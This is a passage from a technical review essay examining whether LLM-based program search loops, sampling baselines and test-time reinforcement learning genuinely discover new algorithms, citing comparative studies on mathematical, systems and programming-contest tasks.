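*What Makes an LLM a Good Optimizer?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) logged 72,000 candidates from 15 models on eight tasks. New records came mostly in the early generations, as we would expect even under independent sampling. Larger edits improved on their parents less often, which fits the sceptic's prediction, although the size of an edit isn't the same as the unfamiliarity of the parent. The rate at which a model's edits beat their parents predicted its final results better than its performance without search did. Replacing some of a model's proposals with those of a model that was worse at refinement sharply reduced results on two of three tasks. The chance that an edit improves on its parent therefore seems to matter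 a great deal, and it differs between models. However, the models were from around 2024, and the runs lasted only 30 generations.

Pelleriti and colleagues, however, found evidence in favour of large edits. The odds of a higher score were 1.55 times as high for edits that changed a program's overall structure, and 3.58 times as high for edits that brought in an outside library. The library result also partly supports the sceptic, because a library is a collection of known procedures.

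The team also tried to reproduce 36 breakthroughs by giving a model each original prompt ten times. The model almost never wrote the same program again, but its new programs typically reached 76% of the original score, which suggests that many breakthroughs did not depend on extraordinary luck. This doesn't show how often the model would improve on the parent program, because a program with 76% of the original score may be worse than its parent.

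Li came closest to the right comparison. Some programs in this study came from searches and others from "walks", in which the system accepted every edit, so the walks show where the model drifts without selection. A single edit improved the searched programs slightly less often than the walk programs (2% against 4% in one setting and 22% against 26% in another), but the difference did not hold up under closer checks. In a further test, Li started new searches from six programs of each kind, matched for quality. After 100 to 150 steps, the searched programs had lost more quality (0.0019 against 0.0003). This is only slight evidence for the sceptic, because it comes from a single setting and the result depended on a few of the starting programs in a longer run.

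In other logs, improvement slows but often doesn't stop. In *LLM-Evolved Pattern Generators for Optimal Classical Planning* (2026), most of the improvement came in the first five of 100 iterations. Yet in every planning domain except one, the best program appeared at iteration 50 or later, in one case at iteration 99.

When a search stops improving, the model may not be the cause. In *Evolution or Illusion?*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) used the same three search methods and run length as in their audit of scoring tasks. On PRISM, EvoX got its best expected score with only 60 of the 200 iterations. AdaEvolve scored higher with the same model, so further improvement was possible. Oved and colleagues found that spending a fixed budget on fresh starts often gives better results than spending it on longer runs.

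The contents of a prompt can also limit a model's search. In *AgentDiscover*, Farahbakhsh, Sela and colleagues (2026) let a coding agent run its own search and found that it became anchored to its earlier reasoning. Their system regularly replaces the agent with a new one that has an empty context but can look up every earlier attempt in a database. They report that this helps the system find new ideas. Ellis and Castro prove that two runs with the same best score can have different chances of improving, because their histories lead to different prompts.

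The chance of improvement falls in most runs, but nobody has shown how much of the fall is due to unfamiliar material. The winning programs that Pelleriti and colleagues traced were only a few edits away from the starting program, so we can't learn from their logs what would happen after 20 large steps.

### Where the new information comes from

A loop around a language model can find something that isn't in the model's training data because the verifier adds information. A simple bound limits how much a single selection can add.

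Suppose the model produces a particular answer x with chance p(x). The best of N samples can be x only if x is among them, so

chance that the selected answer is x ≤ N × p(x)

Choosing the best of N candidates can therefore make an answer at most N times as likely. In information theory, each doubling counts as one bit, so this choice adds at most log₂ N bits.

In the example, the complete set of edits has a chance of 10⁻¹⁰, so the system needs about 33 bits of selection to make it likely. Choosing once among 500 candidates adds at most 9 bits. Five rounds of choosing among 100 candidates also use 500 in total, but each round adds at most 6.6 bits, so together they can add 33. The system would need 10¹⁰ candidates to get 33 bits from a single choice. The pair of edits that works only together also requires many candidates, because it needs about 13 bits at once.

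These bits don't have to be in the training data. The verifier produces them by running the candidates on the problem, and if the problem is unsolved, the outcome may be something nobody knew beforehand. A person usually has to write the verifier, but they can do this without knowing how to find a good answer, as long as they know how to recognise one.

The bound covers only the choice of a winner. Error messages and detailed measurements can add more information if the system puts them into the next prompt. *Verifier-guided discovery of exact high-order mimetic operators with large language models* (2026) reports an experiment on designing numerical methods. The verifier accepted 55.0% of the model's new programs when the model received full measurements of earlier ones. Without an archive, it accepted 16.7%, not much more than the 13.3% for random search.

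Li's route-planning experiments separate the effect of the model's edits from the effect of selection. The programs chose the next city on a tour, and the starting program had a quality of 1. When the system accepted every edit, the average quality fell to 0.852. When it kept only edits that scored better on 64 test maps, the quality rose to 1.068. The best of 300 independent samples reached 1.043, so small steps were not essential for improvement here, but both methods depended on selection by the verifier.

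### Does the model confine the search?

A sceptic can reply that selection only chooses among the model's proposals. If an idea is too implausible under the model to be proposed, the verifier never tests it. Leleu and colleagues likewise describe the search as restricted to a learned subset of plausible programs.

Li's theory puts the reply into a formula. Under idealised conditions, a long search with noisy comparisons visits each program x with a frequency proportional to

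π₀(x) × exp(β f(x))

Here π₀(x) is how often the model would visit x if the system accepted every edit, f(x) is the program's quality, and β is larger when the scores are less noisy. Selection can make a rare program common, but it cannot reach a program with π₀(x) = 0. The formula did not predict real searches well. On bin packing, searches that edited the parent achieved 62% to 88% of the predicted gain, while searches that wrote new programs did better than predicted.

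A model that edits a program repeatedly can visit very few different programs. In *Mutation Without Variation*, Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026) had a model edit a program 300 times in a row and accepted every valid edit. They did this 150 times, with 50 different instructions, in a small language for moving an agent around a grid. The typical run visited about 10 different program structures, compared with about 143 for random changes. Many runs ended up alternating between two programs.

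The wording of the instruction made a large difference. Asking for "a small mutation" produced an average of 1.7 structures, while asking for "exploratory modifications" produced 140, about as many as random changes. GPT-5 Mini with reasoning on produced up to 225. The experiment had no selection and used an invented language, so a search in Python may well be less repetitive. Still, Pelleriti and colleagues found similar repetition in real searches, where about 30% of the lines models added were identical to lines deleted earlier. Repeats waste part of the budget because choosing among 100 copies of one program adds no information.

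But a search needs some restriction of this kind to be feasible. Suppose a useful edit is 100 characters long, each character has 100 possible values, and only one text works. Random typing would produce the edit with chance 10⁻²⁰⁰, so finding it takes 664 bits of information. If the model proposes it with chance 0.01, the verifier has to supply only 6.6 of those bits, and the model supplies the rest. In real tasks many different texts would work, so the gap is smaller, but it is still large. This helps explain why FunSearch did so much worse when random changes replaced the model.

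The sceptic is therefore right that most of the information in a discovered program comes from the model. The verifier contributes much less, but that information can separate a record-breaking program from thousands of plausible failures.

The edits a model is likely to make also change during the search, because they depend on the prompt. Ellis and Castro distinguish two limits. The best score the model can reach from its original prompt limits independent sampling, while the best score it can reach from any prompt limits every loop that uses the model. Taken literally, the second limit is very weak, since a prompt could contain the answer for the model to copy. In practice, a loop has to build its prompts from what it has already found. Each accepted program can make the model likely to make an edit that it would hardly ever have made at the start. If no such prompt makes the right edit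 likely enough, a system can try to change the model's probabilities directly by training it on the problem during the search.

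## How much the search adds over sampling the same model

In the example with five edits, building on the best program greatly reduced the number of tries because the model rarely made even one of the edits. If a model often makes all five in one answer, a search loop adds little. Several teams have measured how much the loop adds on real tasks by comparing it with simpler methods given the same budget.

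### What a candidate costs

Researchers often compare a search loop with independent sampling by giving both the same number of candidates, which favours the search loop. An independent sample needs only the task description, while the prompts in a search loop get longer as the program and the archive grow. Oved and colleagues counted 4,100 to 6,000 tokens per independent sample and 16,000 to 39,000 per search-loop candidate in the runs from their audit of scoring tasks. The average ratio was about six to one, so with equal numbers of candidates, independent sampling gets about a sixth of the tokens.

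Search methods also differ in how many tokens they use per candidate. On the Heilbronn task, AdaEvolve used 1.9 times as many as OpenEvolve. Counting model calls instead of candidates barely corrects for this difference, because later calls in a run have longer prompts.

In *Evolution or Illusion?*, Oved and colleagues note that researchers usually run a method once, or at most three times, with a single budget. With so few runs, luck can also affect how methods rank, and the ranking may well change when someone repeats the experiments.

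### Nine mathematical problems at 20 dollars each

Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, ran ShinkaEvolve and two simple methods on nine problems from the AlphaEvolve white paper, with a budget of $20 per method per problem. All three methods used Gemini 2.5 models and the same short prompts, because hints in a prompt can greatly change the results. ShinkaEvolve ran for 500 to 800 generations on this budget.

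One of the simple methods is independent sampling. The other, which we can call conditioned sampling, writes 20 programs at a time. After the first batch, each prompt includes three programs from the previous batch with their scores. The system picks these three at random from the programs that ran without errors, so a good score doesn't make a program more likely to be picked. After ten batches, it starts over with no earlier programs in the prompt.

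| Problem (and which direction is better) | Best before AlphaEvolve | AlphaEvolve | ShinkaEvolve | Independent sampling | Conditioned sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First autocorrelation inequality (lower) | 1.5098 | 1.5053 | 1.522 | 1.535 | 1.519 |
| Second autocorrelation inequality (higher) | 0.8892 | 0.8962 | 0.8955 | 0.8739 | 0.8795 |
| Uncertainty inequality (lower) | 0.3523 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 |
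| Erdős' minimum overlap (lower) | 0.380927 | 0.380924 | 0.3810 | 0.3811 | 0.3812 |
| Sums and differences of sets (higher) | 1.1447 | 1.1584 | 1.1095 | 1.1237 | 1.1178 |
| Largest to smallest distance among 16 points (lower) | 12.890 | 12.88926 | 12.88923 | 12.88923 | 12.88923 |
| Heilbronn, 11 points (higher) | 0.036 | 0.0365 | 0.0356 | 0.0334 | 0.0365 |
| Kissing number in 11 dimensions (higher) | 592 | 593 | 402 | 438 | 438 |
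| Packing 26 circles (higher) | 2.634 | 2.63586 | 2.63598 | 2.632 | 2.63590 |

Independent sampling did at least as well as ShinkaEvolve on four of the nine problems (two ties and two wins), and conditioned sampling did at least as well on six (two ties and four wins). Conditioned sampling beat independent sampling on four problems and lost on two, which suggests that seeing earlier programs and their scores helps a little even when nobody selects the best ones.

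ShinkaEvolve still did better than independent sampling on five problems. Gideoni and colleagues could afford only one ShinkaEvolve run per problem, and another run might have changed several of these outcomes. ShinkaEvolve also split its budget among three Gemini models of different strengths, as it is designed to do, while the simple methods used only the strongest.

On the kissing number problem, all three methods stayed far below the 592 spheres that people already knew how to arrange. Gideoni and colleagues observe that the models often specify an arrangement directly instead of extending a known one, at least in their first answers. AlphaEvolve reached 593, probably with a much larger budget and more background knowledge, so a tie at 20 dollars doesn't mean that the methods would tie on a long run.

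The team found similar results outside mathematics. In ten programming contests with 50 programs each, both simple methods beat ShinkaEvolve in eight. In ten machine learning competitions with a 24-hour limit, conditioned sampling beat AIDE, a system built for such competitions, in six, but independent sampling beat it in only two. Programs for these competitions almost never ran at the first attempt, so the team had to let the model debug them, even under independent sampling.

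In another test, the systems designed ways of combining several model calls to answer questions from a mathematics competition. Every automated method chose a design that scored well on the questions used for selection, but accuracy fell by more than ten percentage points on a new set. The designs did worse there than a simple majority vote among repeated answers. When the team evaluated the designs ten times instead of three, those from ShinkaEvolve and independent sampling were about equally good. The search had mostly selected designs that had scored well by chance.

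### Five tasks at equal token cost

Oved and colleagues used many more runs, comparing the 600 search runs from their audit with 8,000 independent samples per task. After removing the scorer exploits, they calculated each method's expected best score for the same number of tokens. For each search method, they divided the tokens among whatever number of separate runs worked best.

The table gives the range of the three search methods' leads over independent sampling. The main experiment used GPT-5 mini, and the team repeated parts of it with two other models.

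| Task | GPT-5 mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heilbronn | 23% to 28% | 17% to 26% | not tested |
| Circle packing | 1% to 4% | 1% to 7% | not tested |
| Cloudcast | −1% to 5% | not tested | 53% to 59% |
| Transaction scheduling | 2% to 4% | not tested | 15% to 25% |
| PRISM | 0% | not tested | 6% to 15% |

With GPT-5 mini, the lead was 5% or less in 12 of the 15 combinations of task and method. The other three were all on the Heilbronn task. Oved and colleagues think this task allows a long series of improvements, so editing a good program keeps making it better. The five-edit example illustrates this. On the other four tasks, a fresh program was almost as good as an edited one and much cheaper.

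They call these leads lower bounds because the comparison had to stop while the search methods were still improving. The 8,000 independent samples used between 28 and 48 million tokens per task, while the search runs averaged 194 million, so the team could use only about a fifth of the search data at equal budgets. By that point, independent sampling had nearly stopped improving. The last doubling of the sample count raised its score by 0.4% or less on three tasks, 1.4% on Heilbronn and 3.6% on Cloudcast. With a larger budget, the search methods would probably have moved further ahead.

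Comparing at equal tokens instead of equal numbers of candidates gave independent sampling about six times as many attempts, but the search's average lead fell only from 9% to 7%. The same flattening explains the small change, since the extra attempts added little.

A small percentage difference can also matter a lot on a problem where people have already come close to the optimum, because a discovery there may improve the result by only a fraction of a percent. For 26 circles, 4% of the sum of the radii is about 0.1, more than 50 times the amount by which AlphaEvolve beat the old record. An engineer who wants a good scheduler may still not care about a 4% difference.

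The Gemini 2.5 Flash results are the strongest reason not to generalise. On the three systems tasks, the average lead was about 2% with GPT-5 mini and 30% with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Oved and colleagues first attributed the size of the lead to the task, because Claude Haiku 4.5 showed the same pattern on the two geometry tasks. They now conclude that it also depends on the model.

### Refinement in programming contests

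Neither comparison isolates the effect of refinement, the repeated revision of a single program. Xu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Is Evolution Worth Its Tokens?*, tested refinement on 40 past AtCoder Heuristic Contests. These are programming competitions on problems with no known exact solution, such as planning a patrol route for a car with a camera. Each method had 600,000 tokens of Claude Sonnet 4.6 per problem, which cost about four dollars. Methods could test their programs on five public cases, but their final scores came from hidden cases. The team fixed its predictions before running the experiments.

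| Method | What the prompt contains besides the task | Programs tested per problem | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent sampling | Nothing | 96 | 1426 |
| ShinkaEvolve (the team's own version) | A parent and other programs from the archive | 27 | 1402 |
| Independent refinement | The best and latest programs of the current attempt, with test results | 54 | 1560 |
| FlashEvolve | The same plus short notes, but most later attempts start from the best program so far | 41 | 1542 |

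In independent refinement, the model writes a program, revises it five times and then starts again from the problem statement. This method scored 133 points more than independent sampling and 158 more than ShinkaEvolve. In a separate batch, it beat a version of OpenEvolve by about 200 points.

ShinkaEvolve tested few programs because it used more tokens on each one, with other programs from the archive filling almost half of each prompt. It also gained less from each program. With twice as many tokens, it tested 47 programs, more than FlashEvolve did with the original budget, but was still 108 points behind.

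FlashEvolve is the team's own system, and starting from the best program was supposed to be one of its advantages. In a direct test with five runs per method, starting from the best program led by 41 points, but the experiment could not distinguish a lead of less than 47 points from chance.

Starting from the best program can even do harm. On one contest, FlashEvolve scored zero in 9 of 18 runs. In each of those nine, the first program it kept had passed none of the public cases. Later programs that also passed none only tied with it, so it remained the "best" and the system kept returning to it. A method that starts again from the problem statement can't get stuck this way.

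Xu and colleagues also tested the effect of detailed feedback. The model normally receives the result of each test case, the run times and any error messages. When they replaced these with only the number of valid cases and a total score, the share of partly failing programs that the model fully repaired in its next attempt fell from 52% to 36%. The final scores also fell, but the drop could be due to chance.

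The advantage of refinement is less certain beyond these 40 contests. On ten newer contests held after the model's published knowledge cutoff, independent sampling scored 75.2% and independent refinement 73.2%, a difference well within the noise. Independent refinement beat independent sampling by 78 points with GPT-5.2, but with Gemini 3 Flash all the methods were within 42 points of each other. The token budget was also small for ShinkaEvolve, which depends on an archive. It tested only 27 programs here, compared with 150 in its record circle-packing run, and was still improving when the tokens ran out.

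### Do elaborate archives help?

ShinkaEvolve and refinement differ in so many ways that we can't tell from Xu and colleagues' main result which component is at fault. In *Automated Discovery Has No Universally Superior Harness*, Gupta, Lei and colleagues (2026) began with a simple loop that always edits the best program so far and added components one at a time until they had rebuilt OpenEvolve. They did the same with a method based on tree search. In total, they tested 30 versions with four open models on three mathematical problems, generating more than 3.1 million programs.

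No version reliably beat the simple loop. The most promising one edits a random earlier program 20% of the time and the best program otherwise. A single version would do this well by chance about 2% of the time, but with 30 versions, at least one is quite likely to. The complete OpenEvolve version came last. The best version also varied with the model and the problem. The team got slightly better results by starting 12 versions at once and gradually dropping the ones that were behind, averaging 85.75% against 84.35% for the simple loop at the same cost.

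Gupta and colleagues tested whether an archive improves on feedback alone, but they did not compare feedback with independent sampling from the same model. Their runs were also short, with 160 to 1,600 programs each, and an archive may help only in longer runs.

*Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling* (Beck, Ogren and Kobren, 2026) compares a similar simple loop with repeated sampling. In each round, the loop generates 64 or 512 separate edits of the current best program and keeps only the best result. Repeated sampling always edits the original program. Both methods put one program in each prompt, so giving them equal numbers of candidates is roughly fair. The loop did better on circle packing and Erdős' minimum overlap problem, and about equally well on sums and differences of sets.

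On the circles, it needed about 7,200 programs from gpt-oss-20b, a small open model, to reach a sum of 2.635983, slightly more than AlphaEvolve's. On the minimum overlap problem, Beck and colleagues tried adding an archive of good programs, rules to encourage variety, several programs per prompt, separate populations and the output of the previous program. None significantly improved the results, and most made them worse. They ran each method only three times, with a different model for each problem.

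This is surprising because always editing the best program risks getting stuck in a local optimum, and ShinkaEvolve's results on circle packing levelled off when it worked that way. The batch size may explain the difference. Among 512 edits of the same program, a few are likely to change it enough to escape a local optimum, so the method gets some of its variety from the model instead of an archive.

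Together with the weak results for AlphaProof Nexus's archive when used alone, these studies suggest that feedback often helps and that elaborate archives seldom add much to it. This makes sense because a test result gives the model information it could not have had when it wrote the program, while an archive consists mostly of programs that the model wrote itself and could often write again. Each archived program in the prompt also means that generating the next candidate takes more compute. Error messages help when a program fails some of its tests, but when it runs correctly and only scores too low, details beyond the score may add little.

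*LEVI* (Tanveer, 2026) provides the best evidence on the other side, and argues that a better search can replace a larger model. LEVI begins by asking for programs that differ as much as possible. Its archive, like AlphaEvolve's, then keeps the best program of each type. A small model makes about 90% of the edits, and a larger one occasionally proposes a new approach. On six of seven computer systems tasks, LEVI beat the best published results of five other systems, usually for less than a third of the cost.

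Those published results came from different models and set-ups, so a smaller test is more informative. Tanveer gave LEVI and three other systems the same small model and 750 programs per run. On transaction scheduling, LEVI scored 67.6 and OpenEvolve 59.9. The varied starting programs contributed the most. Without them, LEVI's score fell from 68.3 to 62.8 on this task, and from 50.2 to 42.3 on a task about running jobs on cheap but unreliable cloud machines. A cruder way of sorting the archive made no difference on transaction scheduling but lowered the score by five points on the cloud task, so an archive can matter when several different approaches are worth developing.

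In LEVI, search did not always make up for a weaker model. On a task about balancing the load between processors, the small model alone got stuck at 57.2, and occasional help from the larger one raised the score to 63.9. Tanveer also did not compare the search with independent sampling. Asking for a varied set of first attempts is much like sampling with one extra instruction, so sampling might have produced part of the gain.

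In AgentDiscover, the model decides which earlier attempts to look up. Farahbakhsh and colleagues compared it with four other systems on the task of speeding up a program for a simulated processor. Each system could spend $100 on Claude Opus 5. AgentDiscover's program needed 960 cycles, and the best program from the other systems, EvoX's, needed 1,098. On 11 other tasks, each system was limited to 100 candidates, which is a less equal budget because AgentDiscover's agent can run many experiments before it submits a candidate. Most of the main results come from single runs, although AgentDiscover also had the best average on all nine tasks that the team repeated. An archive of earlier attempts may therefore be more useful when the model can search it than when fixed rules choose what goes into each prompt.

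### Ten records for 28 dollars

A new record doesn't by itself show that the search added anything over sampling the same model. *LLM-Guided Program Evolution for Circle Packing* (Sander, 2026) describes a script of about 400 lines that repeatedly asked Claude Fable 5.1 to rewrite a circle-packing program. The script kept a single best program and a list of recent ideas. The run cost $27.72. Packomania, a public database of the best known packings, accepted ten records from it, for packings of between 101 and 114 circles.

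The starting program had already beaten all ten records before the script first called the model. The loop then raised the total over 12 packing sizes from 59.39 to 59.98, or about 1%. Nearly all of that gain came from the first five calls, which cost about five dollars, and the other nine added only 0.02.

The old records were also weak. The best known sum for 102 circles was 5.055, lower than the 5.164 for 101 circles. Adding a tiny circle in a gap in the 101-circle packing would have beaten the 102-circle record. The script set no records for 26 or 32 circles, the other two sizes in the run. Sander did not test independent sampling, so we don't know whether asking for 14 separate programs would have worked as well as 14 successive rewrites.

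### Is the loop rescuing a weak model?

When independent sampling finds the same result as a search loop, the model has written the winning program in a single answer to a description of the task. A sceptic then can't explain the discovery by saying that many rounds of selection turned the model's mediocre suggestions into something new.

On two of the nine problems that Gideoni and colleagues tested, the uncertainty inequality and the ratio of distances among 16 points, independent sampling improved on the best bounds published before AlphaEvolve. The models are unlikely to have memorised AlphaEvolve's answers, because their knowledge cutoff is January 2025, months before those answers were published. The verifier only picked the best of at most 2,000 programs, which provides no more than 11 bits of information. ShinkaEvolve and conditioned sampling each beat the earlier bounds on four problems,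 so the search loop did help, but independent sampling made half as many improvements without it.

The sceptic can reply that a numerical optimiser inside the program may be mainly responsible for the results, as with the SLSQP edit. Each program could run for up to five minutes, and the uncertainty problem involves choosing just three numbers. This reply is consistent with the recombination version of the limit, but these two results, obtained without a search loop, still contradict the retrieval version.

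The sceptic's claim that the model can't discover much has more support where the loop made a large difference, as on the Heilbronn task or with Gemini 2.5 Flash on Cloudcast. In those cases, single answers from the model fell short. But the model also writes the edits, and the simplest loops do little more than run a program, report the result and prompt the model again. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a model's basic ability and its ability to improve programs during a search are distinct skills. A test that allows only one answer measures basic ability and can badly underestimate the ability to improve programs, so a poor score on it is weak evidence that the model can't discover much.

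## Training the model on the problem while it searches

The search loops described so far keep the model's parameters fixed. Test-time training adjusts them during the search to make high-scoring candidates more likely. It uses reinforcement learning, which developers also use to train reasoning models on large collections of problems, but applies it only to the problem the user wants to solve.

This affects step 1 of the sceptic's argument, that a model gets its procedures from its training data. During the search, the training data grows to include programs nobody had written before. The sceptic then has to argue that this kind of training only brings out what the model could already do.

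### How TTT-Discover works

Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, introduced a system called TTT-Discover and ran it mostly on gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. A run has 50 steps, and in each one:

1. The system picks eight earlier solutions from its archive.
2. The model writes 64 answers for each of them. An answer contains some reasoning and a program.
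3. The scoring program gives each of the 512 answers a reward. If the task is to write fast code, the reward is proportional to 1 divided by the running time, and an invalid program gets 0.
4. The system adds the new solutions to the archive and updates the model's parameters once.

TTT-Discover's rule for picking earlier solutions resembles the one in AlphaProof Nexus, which also favours good candidates that the search has rarely tried. TTT-Discover scores a solution by the best result it has led to, rather than the average result.

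The training also aims for the best single result. Ordinary reinforcement learning maximises the average reward, which suits a model that many people will use many times. Suppose the fastest known program for a task takes 2,000 microseconds. A model that writes a 2,000-microsecond program every time has a far better average reward than one that fails 499 times out of 500 and once writes a program that takes 1,900 microseconds. But only the second model has found a faster program, and its average doesn't matter because nobody needs the model after the run.

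TTT-Discover therefore gives each answer the weight

w = exp(βR) / (average of exp(βR) over answers from the same starting solution)

where R is the answer's reward and β sets how strongly the training favours the best answers. The update makes an answer more likely if w is above 1 and less likely if it is below. Suppose four answers have rewards of 0, 1, 1 and 2, and β is 2.

| Reward | Ordinary training (R − average) | TTT-Discover (w − 1) |
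|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | −0.94 |
| 1 | 0 | −0.58 |
| 1 | 0 | −0.58 |
| 2 | +1 | +2.10 |

Ordinary training doesn't change how likely the model is to give the two average answers, while TTT-Discover makes them less likely. A large β makes training unstable early in a run, but a small β gives very little weight to the tiny improvements that come later, so the system recalculates β for each starting solution. A further term penalizes the model for moving too far from its original behaviour.

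### Results and costs

A TTT-Discover run produces 25,600 answers and costs about $500. Yuksekgonul and colleagues compared the method with the best of 25,600 independent samples from the same model.

| Task (and which direction is better) | Best human result | Best earlier AI result | Independent sampling | TTT-Discover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdős' minimum overlap (lower) | 0.380927 | 0.380924 | 0.380906 | 0.380876 |
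| First autocorrelation inequality (lower) | 1.50973 | 1.50314 | 1.51004 | 1.50287 |
| Second autocorrelation inequality (higher) | 0.9015 | 0.9610 | 0.9344 | 0.9591 |
| TriMul on an H100 chip, in microseconds (lower) | 1,371 | none | 5,390 | 1,161 |
| AtCoder contest 39 (higher) | 566,997 | 558,026 | 554,171 | 567,062 |
| AtCoder contest 58 (higher) | 847,674,723 | 848,373,282 | 772,429,752 | 848,414,228 |

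Training seems to have made the largest difference in TriMul, a competition to write fast code for an operation used in AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. The best independent sample there took almost four times as long as the best human program. On the minimum overlap problem, independent sampling had already beaten AlphaEvolve's record, so training accounts for only part of the improvement. TTT-Discover set no record on the second autocorrelation inequality or on another competition for fast code. In contest 39, it started from a program that would already have come fifth.

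The comparison with independent sampling doesn't separate the effect of training from the effect of building on earlier solutions. The team did this on TriMul by removing each in turn. These are the best running times in microseconds:

| | Starts from scratch each time | Builds on earlier solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed parameters | 5,352 | 2,061 |
| Training | 5,274 | 1,203 |

Training alone achieved almost nothing, but it greatly improved a search that built on its earlier solutions. The training objective also mattered. When the system maximised the average reward instead, its best time was 1,986, barely better than with fixed parameters. These results come from one task, and the team notes that more tuning might have helped the reduced versions.

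The winning programs mostly use familiar methods, which again fits the version of the sceptic's limit that says models can only recombine known ideas. On the first autocorrelation inequality, the model began with gradient-based optimisation, moved on to linear programming similar to that in an earlier human paper, and then learned to focus on the few constraints that mattered most. The organisers of the TriMul competition described the model's strategy as similar to that of the best human entries but better executed.

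### EvoTune, ThetaEvolve and AlphaProof

*Algorithm Discovery With LLMs* (Surina, Mansouri and colleagues, 2025) describes EvoTune, an earlier system that adds training to a search like FunSearch's. From time to time, EvoTune pairs better and worse programs that the model wrote for the same prompt, and trains the model to prefer the better ones. Each round of training starts from the original model and uses good programs from the whole search, which helps preserve variety.

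Surina and colleagues tested three small models on three optimisation tasks, with ten runs each. For every model and task, the 50 best programs were better on average with training than without it. However, the comparison gave both methods the same number of programs and didn't count the computing that training needs. They also report that training nearly always raised the average score, but improving the very best programs took more careful tuning. This supports designing TTT-Discover's training around the best answers.

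*ThetaEvolve* (Wang, Su and colleagues, 2025) trained small models inside a search loop based on OpenEvolve, with an archive of up to 10,000 programs. The reward is usually the program's score, and the system penalises copies of programs it has already seen. On the 26-circle packing problem, a model with 1.5 billion parameters reached a sum of radii of 2.52 with training and 2.25 without it, even though the untrained version ran for three times as many steps. Both sums are below the 2.541 of the simple grid. For a model with 8 billion parameters, training improved the sum only in the sixth decimal place, and both versions beat AlphaEvolve's packing.

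Wang and colleagues then took the small model they had trained on circle packing, fixed its parameters and used it to search on other problems. It did better on average than the original model, so it had probably learned something general about improving programs. Rewarding the model only for correctly formatted edits did not help. Training also worked badly, both here and for TTT-Discover on TriMul, when every attempt began with the starting program.

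Yuksekgonul and colleagues say that TTT-Discover can't yet handle problems where the verifier returns only pass or fail instead of a graded score. AlphaProof has to work with such a verifier, because Lean accepts only complete proofs. Wang and colleagues write that for a hard theorem, AlphaProof creates many variants of the statement in Lean and continues its reinforcement learning on them. A variant might be a special case or a weaker claim. The model can prove some variants before it can prove the target, and each success gives it something to train on.

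Discovery doesn't require changing the model's parameters. Seddas and colleagues, three of whom had worked on EvoTune, kept the model fixed when they found their seven record-breaking codes. In *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search*, Bhan, Raghuraman and colleagues (2026) also used fixed models. They looked for the largest number of ones that fit in a grid of zeros and ones without any three rows and three columns having ones at all nine intersections. For three grid sizes, their constructions matched the known upper limit, which established the exact value, at a cost of less than $30 each. Training can also take little compute, though. *Epistemic Uncertainty for Test-Time Discovery* (2026) describes a variant of TTT-Discover that trains an 8-billion-parameter model on a single graphics processor in about 32 hours and matches the record for 26 circles.

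### Pass@k and the crossing curves

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning with a verifier teaches a model new abilities or only makes existing ones more likely to appear. Most of the evidence comes from ordinary training on many problems, and much of it uses pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is right.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen et al., 2025) compared models' performance on mathematics, coding and visual reasoning before and after reinforcement learning. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the original models caught up and then overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On one mathematics benchmark, an original model with 32 billion parameters led by about nine percentage points at 128 attempts per problem.

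An example with two problems shows how the curves can cross. Suppose the untrained model has a 0.3 chance of solving the first problem and a 0.01 chance of solving the second. Training raises the first chance to 0.9 but reduces the second to zero.

| Attempts (k) | Untrained model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.5% | 45% |
| 8 | 51% | 50% |
| 256 | 96% | 50% |

The trained model is much better for someone who wants one answer, but it can no longer solve a problem that the untrained model could solve given many attempts. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) explains how this can happen. If the right answer is rare, training may commit the model to a different approach before a right answer appears in the samples.

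Yue and colleagues concluded that the untrained models' abilities limit those of the trained ones. To check that the untrained model wasn't just guessing, they examined by hand its reasoning on 25 very hard questions that it had answered correctly in one benchmark, and found at least one sound chain of reasoning for 24 of them. They also found that the untrained model assigned fairly high probabilities to the trained model's answers. By contrast, training a model on a stronger model's worked solutions raised its curve at every k they tested.

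The check on probabilities is weaker than it looks because it covered only two problems and used perplexity, which averages over all the tokens in an answer. If one crucial token in a 1,000-token answer has a probability of one in a million instead of near certainty, the perplexity rises by only 1.4%. An answer can therefore have an ordinary perplexity under the untrained model even though the model would almost never produce it.

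### Longer training and new combinations

One reply is that the training was too short. Yue and colleagues left open whether a model trained for much longer could overtake the untrained one. According to *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, 2026), a later project called ProRL reported that prolonged training let the model solve some problems that the original had missed even with extensive sampling.

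The total can also hide gains. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked problems that a model had failed to solve in 256 tries. The model became able to solve some of them during ordinary training, but lost the ability to solve other problems it had solved before. Part of the gain could be luck, because a model with a one-in-1,000 chance of solving a problem on each try has a 23% chance of solving it at least once in 256 new tries.

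Another reply comes from experiments that control what the model knows beforehand. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) taught a model a set of invented functions that transform strings of text. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on combinations in which one function's output becomes the next one's input. The model learned to handle combinations it had never seen, including longer ones than in training. Ordinary next-token training on the same data did not achieve this. The skill also carried over to a different task if the model already knew that task's basic operations.

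The training problems had to require the model to combine skills. Yuan and colleagues found that reinforcement learning on single functions improved the model's performance on those functions but didn't teach it to combine them. *OMEGA* (2025) reports a similar result in mathematics, where models that had mastered two skills separately usually failed when a problem needed both.

In 2026, two controlled studies reached apparently opposite conclusions. In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) trained versions of a small model to solve arithmetic puzzles by working forwards from the start, backwards from the result, or both. After reinforcement learning on harder puzzles, the version trained on both methods used the right one for each puzzle and reached at least 95% accuracy. Versions trained on only one method levelled off at about 50% to 60%, and none developed the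 other.

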